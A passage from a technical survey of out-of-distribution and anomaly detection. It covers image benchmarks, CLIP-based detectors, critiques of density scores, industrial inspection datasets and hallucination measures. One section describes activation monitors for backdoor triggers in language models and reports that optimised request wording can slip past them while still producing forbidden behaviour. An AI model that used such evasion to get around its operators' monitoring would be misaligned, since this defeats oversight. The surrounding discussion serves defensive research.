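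Outlier exposure does best on CIFAR-10, where the unrelated training images are photographs of objects, like the near test images. The test classes were not among them, so this is a real gain. But on the far ImageNet-200 sets, outlier exposure scores slightly worse than MSP on an ordinary classifier. (There is no entry for ImageNet-1K because it is hard to find training outliers that don't overlap with the test images.)

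Far images usually differ from the training images in style as well as in class. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines both its near and far groups by a change of class, with an obvious change of style only in the far group. A detector may therefore score well on far images just by picking up the change of style. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tries to separate the two changes. It takes images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, in classes that do not overlap with the 1,000 the classifier knows, so the photographs are much like the training images and differ mainly in class.

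Detectors do worse on ImageNet-OOD than on a set of textures. When Li and colleagues applied MSP to a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized image network, it wrongly accepted 77% of the ImageNet-OOD images and 66% of the textures at the 95% threshold. With ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a far larger network, it accepted 56% and 48%.

### Detectors that use class names

A classifier learns its classes only as numbered outputs, so its training doesn't use the word "dog". A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images paired with captions. It turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when the text fits the image. An engineer can build a detector without training on the known classes by writing a phrase for each one, such as "a photo of a dog", and comparing each input image with every phrase.

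The basic score, Maximum Concept Matching or MCM, is the MSP with similarities in place of logits:

MCM(x) = max over j of exp(s_j/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)].

Here s_j is the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase for class j, and the temperature τ controls how strongly small differences count. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, report an average FPR95 of 42% and an AUROC of 0.908 for MCM, with ImageNet-1K as the normal data and four far sets. MCM uses only the last layer of CLIP, so they tried averaging the scores from several layers, which they chose using only unlabelled normal images. Their best version reduced the FPR95 to 29%, but the improvement was uneven. On one size of CLIP, the detector accepted 26% of texture images, down from 57%, but 46% of images from a collection of scenes, up from 37%.

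Like a softmax classifier, MCM can't assign any probability to "neither". Negative labels address this. These are names of things outside the known classes, and the detector includes them in the comparison. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, use the score

S(x) = (highest probability of a known class) − 0.25 · (highest probability of a negative label),

where the probabilities run over both sorts of name. Suppose that an airplane picture's similarities, after division by τ, are 20 for "dog", 18 for "cat" and 24 for "airplane". Without the negative label, the probability of "dog" is 0.88 and the picture looks familiar. With it, "dog" falls to 0.02 and "airplane" takes 0.98, so the score is about −0.23 and the detector flags the picture.

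The names have to be chosen before the unfamiliar images arrive, which is difficult. Some detectors use a vague phrase such as "an unrelated object". Xu and colleagues prompt a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, for names. For near OOD inputs, they show it a typical picture of each known class. This worked badly for far OOD inputs because the model kept producing names of things that looked like the picture. For those inputs, they instead use a language model to generate a distant category, make a picture of it with an image generator, and show that picture to the multimodal model.

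On four small collections, of birds, cars, food and pets, this lowered the average FPR95 from 5.8% for MCM to 1.4%. But using the largest raw similarity to a known class, without softmax or negative labels, gave 1.6%, so the test was too easy to show much about the more elaborate procedure.

Other variants use no extra names. *△Energy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets the highest similarity to zero and measures how much the energy changes. The energy changes more for an image with one strong match than for an image with only weak matches. The paper reports that this method, combined with a training step based on the same idea, improves AUROC by 10% to 25% over recent methods.

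Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that ordinary image noise did little harm to these detectors, but rewording the phrases could change their performance substantially. Deliberately corrupting the text did even more damage. An operator who edits the list of class names may therefore change the detector's performance, even if the model stays the same.

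CLIP learned from a huge number of internet images, which surely included airplanes, so airplanes are "out-of-distribution" here only in the sense that they are missing from the list of names. For many applications the list is what matters, but success on this test is not evidence that CLIP can detect kinds of objects absent from its training data.

### OODBench

*OODBench* tests models that can discuss any object and so have no fixed list of classes. It measures whether a model answers questions correctly, rather than whether a detector flags an image. It contains about 40,000 yes-or-no items, each asking whether an everyday scene or street view contains a certain object. It selects the OOD items using two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well each object's name matches its image. An item counts as hard when both scores are low, for instance because the object is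 in the background or has an unusual form.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was right on 92% of the ordinary items and 65% of the hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. Google's Gemini fell from 91% to 64%. Some models failed mostly because they overlooked objects. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, recognised 84% of the objects in the ordinary items and 41% in the hard ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on hard items to 73% but lowered GPT-4o's on ordinary items to 78%.

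All of these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The way the test selects hard items is a more lasting problem. It picks items that two models of a related kind, CLIP and BLIP-2, match poorly, so the tested models were likely to find them hard too. Using other scoring models changed the tested models' accuracy by at most about two points, so the drop isn't specific to that pair. But the test doesn't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. A small car half-hidden behind a bus can be difficult for any viewer, however many such cars were in the training data.

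### What a classifier's uncertainty measures

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors measure the wrong thing. An OOD detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Logit scores such as MSP measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign, and feature scores measure whether the input's features lie far from those of the training data. Either kind of score can flag an input from the same source as the training data or miss one from a different source, and better formulas won't fix that.

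Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes the two. The Mahalanobis distance, a score based on these features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

To measure how much of the error comes from this kind of overlap, they built an oracle. They took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, collected the features of both normal and OOD images, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. They then tested it on images it had not seen. A real detector never gets OOD examples from the very set it will face, so the oracle's score stands in for the best that any method could do with those features. On the harder sets even the oracle made errors, and Li and colleagues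 call these irreducible. (Strictly, they are irreducible for a linear reader. A more flexible one might find differences that the oracle missed.)

A second oracle found the directions in feature space that best separated the normal images from one particular OOD set, and computed the Mahalanobis distance in those directions only. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, which suggests that the features often contained the relevant information but irrelevant differences obscured it. The best directions depended on the OOD set, so an engineer can't choose them well without knowing what kind of OOD inputs the system will receive. With one network, the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

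Logit scores fail when a normal input is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the 1,000 classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, but each has only one official label, so a classifier's uncertainty about them is reasonable. Li and colleagues used labels from human annotators to pick out these images, which came from the same source as the training data, and tested whether logit scores could separate them from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 0.6, which means the detectors gave them scores much like those of images from a different source.

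The opposite failure occurs when the classifier confidently labels an unfamiliar input. On images of striped textures, all the logit scores did about as well as guessing. Over 14 networks and three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the averages for the largest logit, energy and entropy were also above 60%. These scores track the classifier's certainty and can stay the same when the source of an image changes.

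Li and colleagues found the same pattern in text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96% accurate on data like its training data. When the sentences came from image captions, MSP accepted about 96% of them. This example is weaker than the others because the captions take the same three labels as the training data, so they don't need to be flagged if the model still labels them correctly.

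### Attempts to repair the detectors

According to the same paper, several popular remedies don't solve the problem. Adding a feature score to a logit score helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Bayesian methods and ensembles train or simulate several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. As the amount of normal training data grows, the networks come to agree even on unfamiliar inputs, such as airplanes shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. Li and colleagues tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, and detection got worse as they added training data.

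As already mentioned, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10 points in one experiment. The network in that experiment was trained on CIFAR-10, and the outliers came from 597 other classes. Outlier exposure did not improve detection of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the loss of accuracy can be small. Zhang and colleagues measured a fall from 95.1% to 94.6%.

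Perhaps the most natural fix is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Negative labels seem to have the same weakness. They cover a much wider range of inputs, because a name is much easier to add than a set of photographs, but someone still has to think of the right names.

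Larger models help, as does training on more varied images, which teaches networks features that tell more things apart. Detection generally improves with accuracy on ImageNet, but progress on ImageNet-OOD is slow. Even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which learned from internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect, and the best real detector was well below the oracle. Li and colleagues argue that methods that model the density of normal data without class labels also have flaws.

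### Replies to the critique

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds directly to the critique and calls his findings complementary to it. When he tested a detector on scanned documents, its AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. The benchmark treated memos as the unfamiliar class, but the model had learned that class in training and the detector had used memos as examples of normal data. The detector correctly classified memos as familiar, which the benchmark counted as an error. After Balachandran removed the memos from training and refitted everything, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

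Some apparent failures of detectors are mistakes in the test, and a better protocol removes them. But this particular mistake seems rare in the standard benchmarks, so it isn't grounds for dismissing the critique. Balachandran devised a check for it, which correctly identified 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated tests and cleared 31 of 32 clean ones. When he applied the check to 24 standard pairs of image collections, it flagged only one, which he considers hard rather than contaminated.

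His clean tests support it. In 19 settings, a linear reader trained on labelled OOD examples separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched its performance. Li and colleagues measured the same difference with their oracle, using other data and models.

One can read that gap less harshly than Li and colleagues do, because part of it comes from the oracle having seen examples of the OOD set, which gives it information that no method could extract from normal data alone. A misdirected score can also still be useful, since an AUROC of 0.90 on far images means that uncertainty and a foreign source often go together in practice. But the critique does establish that the two need not go together, and that a detector's score doesn't indicate whether they do in a given case.

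### What the choice of test set decides

The same detector can perform very well or poorly depending on which collections supply the normal and OOD images. Xu and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 0.5% for MCM with cars as the normal data. Meza De la Jara and colleagues measured 42% with ImageNet-1K as the normal data, using the same size of CLIP and the same four sources of OOD images. Cars resemble one another and look nothing like wildlife or textures, whereas ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that almost any photograph resembles one of them.

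The labels "near" and "far" can be misleading. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by what the images show. On CIFAR-100, MSP scored 0.803 on the near group and only 0.778 on the far group, which is supposed to be easier. For ImageNet, they grouped the datasets by how well detectors performed on them, because similarity of meaning is hard to judge across 1,000 classes. The near datasets for ImageNet are therefore harder by construction.

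Test data can also influence a detector through tuning. Some earlier researchers used the test images to choose their detectors' settings. In the first version of OpenOOD, the classes that supplied images for outlier exposure overlapped with the OOD test classes, which turned detection into ordinary classification. The newer version keeps these classes separate. Pre-training can still expose a network to test images. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, and some networks learned from that dataset before specialising in ImageNet-1K. Li and colleagues found that these networks' AUROC rose sharply while their accuracy hardly changed.

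Most benchmarks also leave out unusual inputs that the classifier could still label correctly. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the inputs a detector should accept, so that flagging them would lower its score. All the current methods did poorly on this test. A detector that flags every change of style would score well on the usual far sets but raise false alarms in a camera that has to work in the rain.

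The test compares detectors fairly on a fixed pair of collections, but a detector's failure supports a more general conclusion than its success. If a confidence-based detector fails on one set of striped textures, that is enough to refute the claim that low confidence marks everything unfamiliar, whereas a high AUROC on wildlife photographs supports no conclusion about X-rays.

### When OOD inputs are rare

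The tester also decides how many OOD inputs to include. In the ImageNet-1K benchmark, one near-OOD set has 49,000 images, compared with 45,000 normal ones. A detector with an FPR95 of 60%, a little better than the MSP average that Li and colleagues found, would catch 19,600 of the OOD images and raise 2,250 false alarms, so about nine in ten of its flags would be correct.

A deployed system might receive a mix closer to the earlier example, with 100 OOD inputs in 100,000. This detector would raise the same 4,995 false alarms as the detector in that example, but catch only 40 of the 100 OOD inputs. Someone who checks all 5,035 flags will find about one OOD input for every 126 flags, and will still miss 60.

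The detector still has some use. A random sample of 5,035 inputs would contain about five OOD ones, so checking the same number of flagged inputs finds eight times as many. That may be enough for a team looking for new kinds of data to label. The detector is much less useful as an alarm in a car, where each false alarm might cause unnecessary braking. The operator could move the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then catch fewer than 40 OOD inputs, and FPR95 does not show how many fewer.

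## Benchmark tests of detectors that model only normal data

The detectors in the last section all rely on a classifier or a list of class names, but a bottle factory may have neither. It has plenty of photographs of good bottles and few of broken ones, and nobody can list in advance every way a bottle might break. Its detector therefore has to learn from good bottles alone. This task is called anomaly detection, but the same methods can also detect OOD inputs.

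### Ways to model normal data

One-class methods draw a boundary around the normal examples. A neural version trains a network f to send every normal example close to a fixed point c, and scores an input by how far from c it lands:

score(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖².

The designer has to stop the network from sending every input to c, which would make the training loss zero and the score useless.

An Isolation Forest does a similar job without a neural network. It cuts the data at random places until each point is alone, and points that need few cuts count as unusual. Among the values 3, 4, 5, 6 and 40, a single random cut has a 34/37 (92%) chance of isolating the 40. The method works on tables of numbers, not raw images, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) applied it to a classifier's softmax probabilities.

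Reconstruction methods train a network to compress normal images and rebuild them. They score each image by its reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the rebuilt version. A network trained only on images of undamaged bottles should rebuild a cracked bottle badly around the crack. If the network is too flexible, it may rebuild the crack as well, and the error stays small.

Density models assign each input a probability density p(x), and the detector flags inputs where p(x) is low. The density must add up to 1 over all possible inputs, so raising it on the training examples lowers it elsewhere. Diers and Pigorsch point out that nearest-neighbour distance estimates density indirectly, because distant neighbours mean that few normal points lie nearby.

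### A patch-memory method step by step

A defect may cover only a tiny part of an image, so many inspection systems compare small patches instead of whole images. PatchCore, from 2022, is the best-known example. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that trains no weights and gets its features from DINOv3, a large pretrained image network.

1. Set aside an eighth of the normal images for choosing a threshold. Vary the brightness of the others at random by up to 20%, to imitate changes in lighting.
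2. Cut each image into overlapping tiles and run them through DINOv3. For every patch of 16 by 16 pixels, store the features from four different layers of the network.
3. Thin out the memory, since thousands of patches may show the same plain background. For each stored patch, count how many of its 100 nearest neighbours are closer than the average neighbour distance. Keep the patches with the lowest counts, which are the rarer kinds.
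4. For each patch of a test image, find the distance to the nearest stored patch in each of the four layers, and average the four distances.
5. Measure the same distances on the normal images set aside earlier. Take the value that 95% of them fall below, multiply it by between 1.3 and 1.5, and mark every test patch above the result.
6. Join up broken lines in the marked area and fill enclosed holes.

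Suppose each patch has only two features, and the memory holds (1, 1), (2, 1) and (5, 4). A test patch at (2, 2) is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, and a patch of scratched metal at (8, 8) is 5 units from its nearest neighbour. If 95% of distances on the reserved images are below 1.2 and the multiplier is 1.4, the threshold is 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68. The method accepts the first patch and marks the scratched one.

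This closely resembles Garov and Chaudhuri's ball learner, but here the radius comes from normal images alone rather than from a known gap, so defects may fall inside the ball.

Comparing patches one at a time also misses faults in how the parts fit together. Roming and colleagues found that their method often failed to detect missing pieces, such as the contents of an empty vial. Other detectors that work from local differences also miss such faults. *Flownomaly* (2026) describes a case in which two wires in a cable were swapped and the detector marked nothing, because each piece of wire looked normal by itself.

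### Near-perfect scores on MVTec AD

The standard test for these detectors is MVTec AD, which the machine-vision company MVTec released in 2019. It covers 15 kinds of object and surface, including bottles, cables, pills and leather, with 3,629 normal images for training and 1,725 images for testing. According to *MambaADv2* (2026), PatchCore separates normal from defective images perfectly for bottles and hazelnuts, and its AUROC is 0.998 for cables and 0.966 for pills.

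INP-Former, a reconstruction method from 2025, handles all 15 categories with one model. It summarises each test image in a few lists of features, called prototypes, and rebuilds the image's features from them. Most of a damaged item is still normal, so the prototypes mainly describe normal material and the model rebuilds the damaged area poorly. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained INP-Former in *Reproducing INP-Former* and got an average AUROC of 0.997, the same as the original paper.

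These scores leave almost no room for improvement, and detectors don't need much normal data to reach them. *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.964 from a single normal image per category and 0.989 from sixteen. One image can be enough only if the normal images are very similar, as they are in MVTec AD, where the photographers aligned the objects and used plain backgrounds. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds with random textures and left the objects and defects unchanged. Scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points, depending on the method, and the ranking of the methods sometimes changed.

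A detector with a near-perfect AUROC can also miss many defects at a fixed threshold. Liang and Osorio Rivera set one threshold for all categories, two standard deviations above the average score of normal test images. Only 63.6% of the 250 images with the smallest defects scored above it. Scores rose with the size of the defect, although they had expected large defects to be harder to detect because these leave less normal material to draw prototypes from.

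INP-Former does not learn a general notion of damage. Without retraining, a version trained on a different collection of industrial parts had an AUROC of 0.692 on the inspection dataset MVTec AD. On VisA, another inspection dataset, its AUROC was 0.515, about the same as guessing. Retraining about 5% of the model on normal images from each new dataset raised these figures to 0.982 and 0.944. A factory that changes its product therefore needs new normal images, but perhaps not a whole new model.

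### What makes MVTec AD 2 harder

By 2025 the leading methods often differed by less than one percentage point on the older datasets. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a replacement with more than 8,000 images of eight products. Some products, like vials and fruit jelly, are transparent. Others, like rice and walnuts, lie in overlapping heaps, so no two normal images look alike. Some defects are extremely small, and the test images include lighting conditions that the training images don't.

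Liang and Osorio Rivera trained INP-Former on the new normal images, and its average AUROC was 0.634. For wall plugs it was 0.461, slightly worse than guessing. Using one prototype instead of six, which does worse on the older sets, raised the average only to 0.658.

Changed lighting explains little of this drop. Under regular lighting alone, the six-prototype model had an AUROC of 0.682. Underexposed images lowered that by four points, while overexposed ones made almost no difference. These comparisons are noisy because there are at most 12 normal images per product and lighting condition, but the products and their defects seem to account for most of the difficulty.

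Other tests isolate the effect of changed conditions. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) adds blur, noise or a change of brightness to the normal test images only, so a detector that reacts to these changes raises false alarms. It also uses photographs of aircraft-engine blades taken under different conditions from the training photographs, on which a version of its own patch-based method reached an AUROC of 0.729.

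### Where scores stood in 2026

Yearly competitions on MVTec AD 2 score how well a detector marks the defective pixels. They use the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of marked pixels that are defective, with recall, the share of defective pixels that the detector marks:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

A precision of 50% and a recall of 75% give an F1 of 60%. The organisers keep the correct answers for the main test images secret. In the 2025 competition they accepted only two submissions a week from each account, which made it difficult to tune a detector to the test.

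| Method | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| ISVL, 2025 winner | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD, May 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for the older methods and the 2025 winner. Newer entries lose much less performance under mixed lighting than MSFlow or EfficientAD, and many were trained on artificially altered copies of the normal images. But an F1 of 57% is still far below the scores on the original set, even allowing for the stricter measure.

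PatchCore's F1 of 3.7% probably makes it look worse than it is. F1 depends on the chosen threshold, whereas AU-PRO, another common measure, averages the share of each defect that the detector covers over a range of thresholds. With images of 512 by 512 pixels, PatchCore has an AU-PRO of 41.9% and EfficientAD 40.0%, according to figures that Liang and Osorio Rivera collected, although EfficientAD's F1 is four times as high. PatchCore therefore seems to rank the pixels about as well as EfficientAD but to have a badly chosen threshold, which is a serious fault in a factory but easier to fix than poor ranking. Shrinking the images to 256 by 256 pixels lowers PatchCore's AU-PRO to 28.8%, presumably because small defects disappear.

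The averages also combine scores for very different products. SuperADD scores 88% on fabric under regular lighting and 86% under mixed lighting, but only 12% and 0.4% on cans. Roming and colleagues observe that some defects on the cans are barely visible to the human eye.

### Density models that prefer unfamiliar images

Inspection systems mostly use distances and reconstruction errors. Density models instead estimate directly how probable an input is under the training distribution, which seems more principled but can fail. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on CIFAR-10, and the models gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that flags low likelihood would therefore have accepted the house numbers more readily.

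The reason lies largely in how likelihoods add up. One common kind of density model predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and multiplies the probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose the model gives each value in a detailed photograph a probability of 1/8, and each value in a smooth picture a probability of 1/4 because neighbouring pixels are nearly the same. The smooth picture then gets 2^3072 times the likelihood, whatever it shows. Li and colleagues report that normalizing flows, another family of density models, also learn local correlations between pixels more than what the image depicts.

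### Why low density is the wrong criterion

A perfect density model would not solve the problem either. To decide whether x came from a different source, one has to compare how probable x is under each source. Bayes' rule makes the probability that x is OOD depend on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | normal),

and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves. Normal data follow N(0, 1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data follow N(2, 1).

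| Point | Density under N(0, 1) | Density under N(2, 1) | More likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.0000015 | normal, by a factor of about 3,000 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | OOD, by a factor of about 7 |

A density detector flags −3 before 2, because −3 is rarer among normal data. If the two sources are equally common, this order is wrong. The ratio of the anomalous density to the normal density is exp(2x − 2), so the best detector flags only points above 1, which include 2 but not −3.

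The error reduces accuracy by a fair amount. In this example, ranking points by the ratio instead of by the true density of the normal data raises the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.921. A badly wrong model of the normal data can also reach 0.921. If an engineer models the normal data as N(−10, 1), nearly every real point lies to the right of the peak, so the modeled density falls steadily as x rises and the detector ranks points just as the ratio does.

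Flagging low-density inputs would be exactly right if OOD inputs were spread evenly over all possible inputs, because p(x | OOD) would then be constant. One could defend density detectors by assuming this, since nobody knows the OOD source in advance, but what counts as evenly spread depends on how the input is measured. For example, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have the same density at 0.1 and 0.9. If their squares are recorded instead, these points become 0.01 and 0.81, with densities of 5 and 0.56. The ratio of two sources' densities at a given point would not change, because squaring rescales both by the same factor.

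Someone also has to choose how finely the model divides normal data into categories, and the right choice depends on what they want to detect. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that tracks breeds will rate every dog as more anomalous than any cat. For detecting airplanes, it would be better to model only "cat" and "dog".

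### Attempts to repair the likelihood

Two of the best-known repairs use a substitute for the missing half of the ratio. Serrà and colleagues proposed correcting for image complexity with an ordinary file compressor. An input with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so likelihoods can be compared with file sizes. Suppose a familiar photograph takes 10,000 bits under the density model and 13,000 under the compressor, while an image of a house number takes 7,000 and 8,000. The house number has the higher likelihood, but the model saves only 1,000 bits on it, compared with 3,000 on the photograph, so a detector that flags small savings correctly ranks the house number as the more unusual input.

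Ren and colleagues instead divided the model's likelihood for an image by a second model's. Diers and Pigorsch explain that this method splits an image into a background and a part that determines its class. If the second model has learned only the background, dividing cancels the background and leaves the part that determines the class.

Both corrections greatly improved detection on the kind of dataset pairs where the failure had appeared. But each relies on a guess about how unfamiliar inputs differ from normal ones, and can fail if they differ in some other way, such as only in their backgrounds.

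Another repair, the typicality test, flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, because the densest point need not be typical. For example, a vector of 3,072 independent draws from N(0, 1) nearly always has a length close to √3072, or about 55. The all-zero vector has the highest density, yet samples almost never fall near it. A typicality test can catch the house numbers, but it misses any OOD input whose likelihood falls in the normal range. Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on the quantity measured. The all-zero vector has an abnormal length, but the average of its values is 0, which is typical.

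Their experiments suggest that better density models will not remove the difficulty. They modelled a network's features for ImageNet photographs, then made the model fit worse by replacing its estimates of how the features vary with a cruder assumption. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. With models trained on photographs of celebrities, detection of CIFAR-10 images improved at first as the fit improved, but eventually got worse. They also used the training loss of a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, as the score. This detected wildlife photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures.

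### Anomaly detection on a language model's activations

The same methods can run on a language model's activations, the values its layers compute, instead of on images. The operator records the activations while the model handles ordinary requests and fits a detector, such as the Mahalanobis distance, to them. The detector then flags requests whose activations lie far from the recorded ones. This is meant to catch cases where the answer looks ordinary but the model produced it in an unusual way, for instance because a hidden trigger phrase from poisoned training data has switched its behaviour. The operator does not have to specify what to look for, as they would when searching for particular features, such as those that indicate whether a model knows a name.

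In 2025 researchers tested detectors that model only normal data on models trained to answer differently when a certain cue appeared. Some detectors separated the two kinds of answer well on some tasks, but none worked across all tasks and models. Other researchers found that an attacker who can optimise the wording of a request can often bring the model's activations back into the normal range and still get the forbidden behaviour.

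False alarms are also likely, for the same reason that −3 was a false alarm. A harmless request in a rare language may produce activations far from any that were recorded. A trigger phrase in an everyday request may barely change the activations, so the detector could miss it.

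## Tests of whether language models recognise what they do not know

An anomaly detector can miss a request for something the model never learned. Training text contains many sentences about when people were born, so a question about an obscure person's birthday may produce much the same activations as one about a celebrity's, even though the model lacks the answer. It is therefore often more useful to test whether a language model can tell that it lacks a fact, and whether it then declines to answer.

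In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Why a fluent answer appears without the fact

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, using the same softmax formula as the cat-and-dog classifier, and then draws one. After "Adam Kalai was born on", a date is by far the most likely continuation. Kalai's date of birth may appear in the training text once or never, but the model has learned how to write a date from millions of other sentences, so its answer is equally fluent in either case.

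People rarely write down that they don't know a stranger's birthday, so the training text does little to teach the model to answer "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting the training text well leads to errors even if every statement in that text is true. Their proof concerns the base model, which is the result of the first and largest stage of training. It compares writing valid statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, when half are valid and half are random errors. A base model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then

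share of output that is wrong ≥ 2 · m − V/E − δ.

Here m is how often the sorting goes wrong, and V and E are the numbers of acceptable and wrong answers to a question. A birthday question has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that consist of statements above the threshold. In the birthday example, if m is 10% and δ is 1%, at least about 18.5% of the output is wrong. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the training text better.

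For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the lower bound on a base model's error rate depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. A naturalist who has seen many species only once should expect that many others remain unseen. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all.

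Invented answers are avoidable under the theorem. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything. Its δ is large because "I don't know" is far more common in its replies than in the training text. Later training could make a language model decline more often too. Models also make errors that don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one.

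### Reading out a model's uncertainty

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A common measure of miscalibration groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the average is 10 points. If the model had instead stated 65% confidence for all 200 answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

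Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. They work well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on such questions, but reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred outputs, made it less so. For free-text answers, the probability is divided among different wordings. If a model gives 30% each to "Lyon", "In Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon", the probability of any one wording understates its 90% confidence in Lyon.

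Another test is to ask the model how confident it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites mixed evidence. One group found that, with the right prompt, the probabilities were better calibrated in larger models, while others found stated confidence to be of limited use, especially in new settings. The statement of confidence is also generated text, so it may be as fluent and as poorly founded as the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, points out that one can't tell genuine introspection from invention through conversation alone.

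Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal presented in *Nature* in 2024, doesn't rely on the model's statements about itself. In the accompanying post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Oxford's OATML group notes that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of wrong answer. The method targets only confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that tend to change when the question is repeated. Its simplest form has three steps.

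1. Ask the model the same question several times, drawing the tokens at random each time.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p_g · ln p_g, where p_g is the share of answers in group g.

The table works through three questions with ten answers each. In each case all ten answers are worded differently.

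| The ten answers | Entropy, grouped by wording | Entropy, grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Eight name Lyon and two name Grenoble | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Ten different birthdays | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| All ten name the same wrong city | 2.30 | 0 |

Grouping the ten answers by wording puts each in its own group, so the entropy is always ln 10, or 2.30. Grouping by meaning separates the model that mostly answers "Lyon" from the one that makes up a new birthday each time. It would also have flagged DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Kalai, since three different dates in three attempts give the highest possible entropy for three samples.

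But in the last row the model is wrong and the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. This can happen when the training text repeats a popular mistake. Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford release (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and he regards confident, systematic failures as the most dangerous kind. Semantic entropy measures how stable the answer is across repeated samples, not whether it would change if the fact were different, so the text-only system that always reports 3.2 mg of lead would pass every time.

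The method is also slower, because it needs ten answers and many comparisons instead of one answer. Gal considers this a minor drawback where reliability matters.

### Features that respond to familiar names

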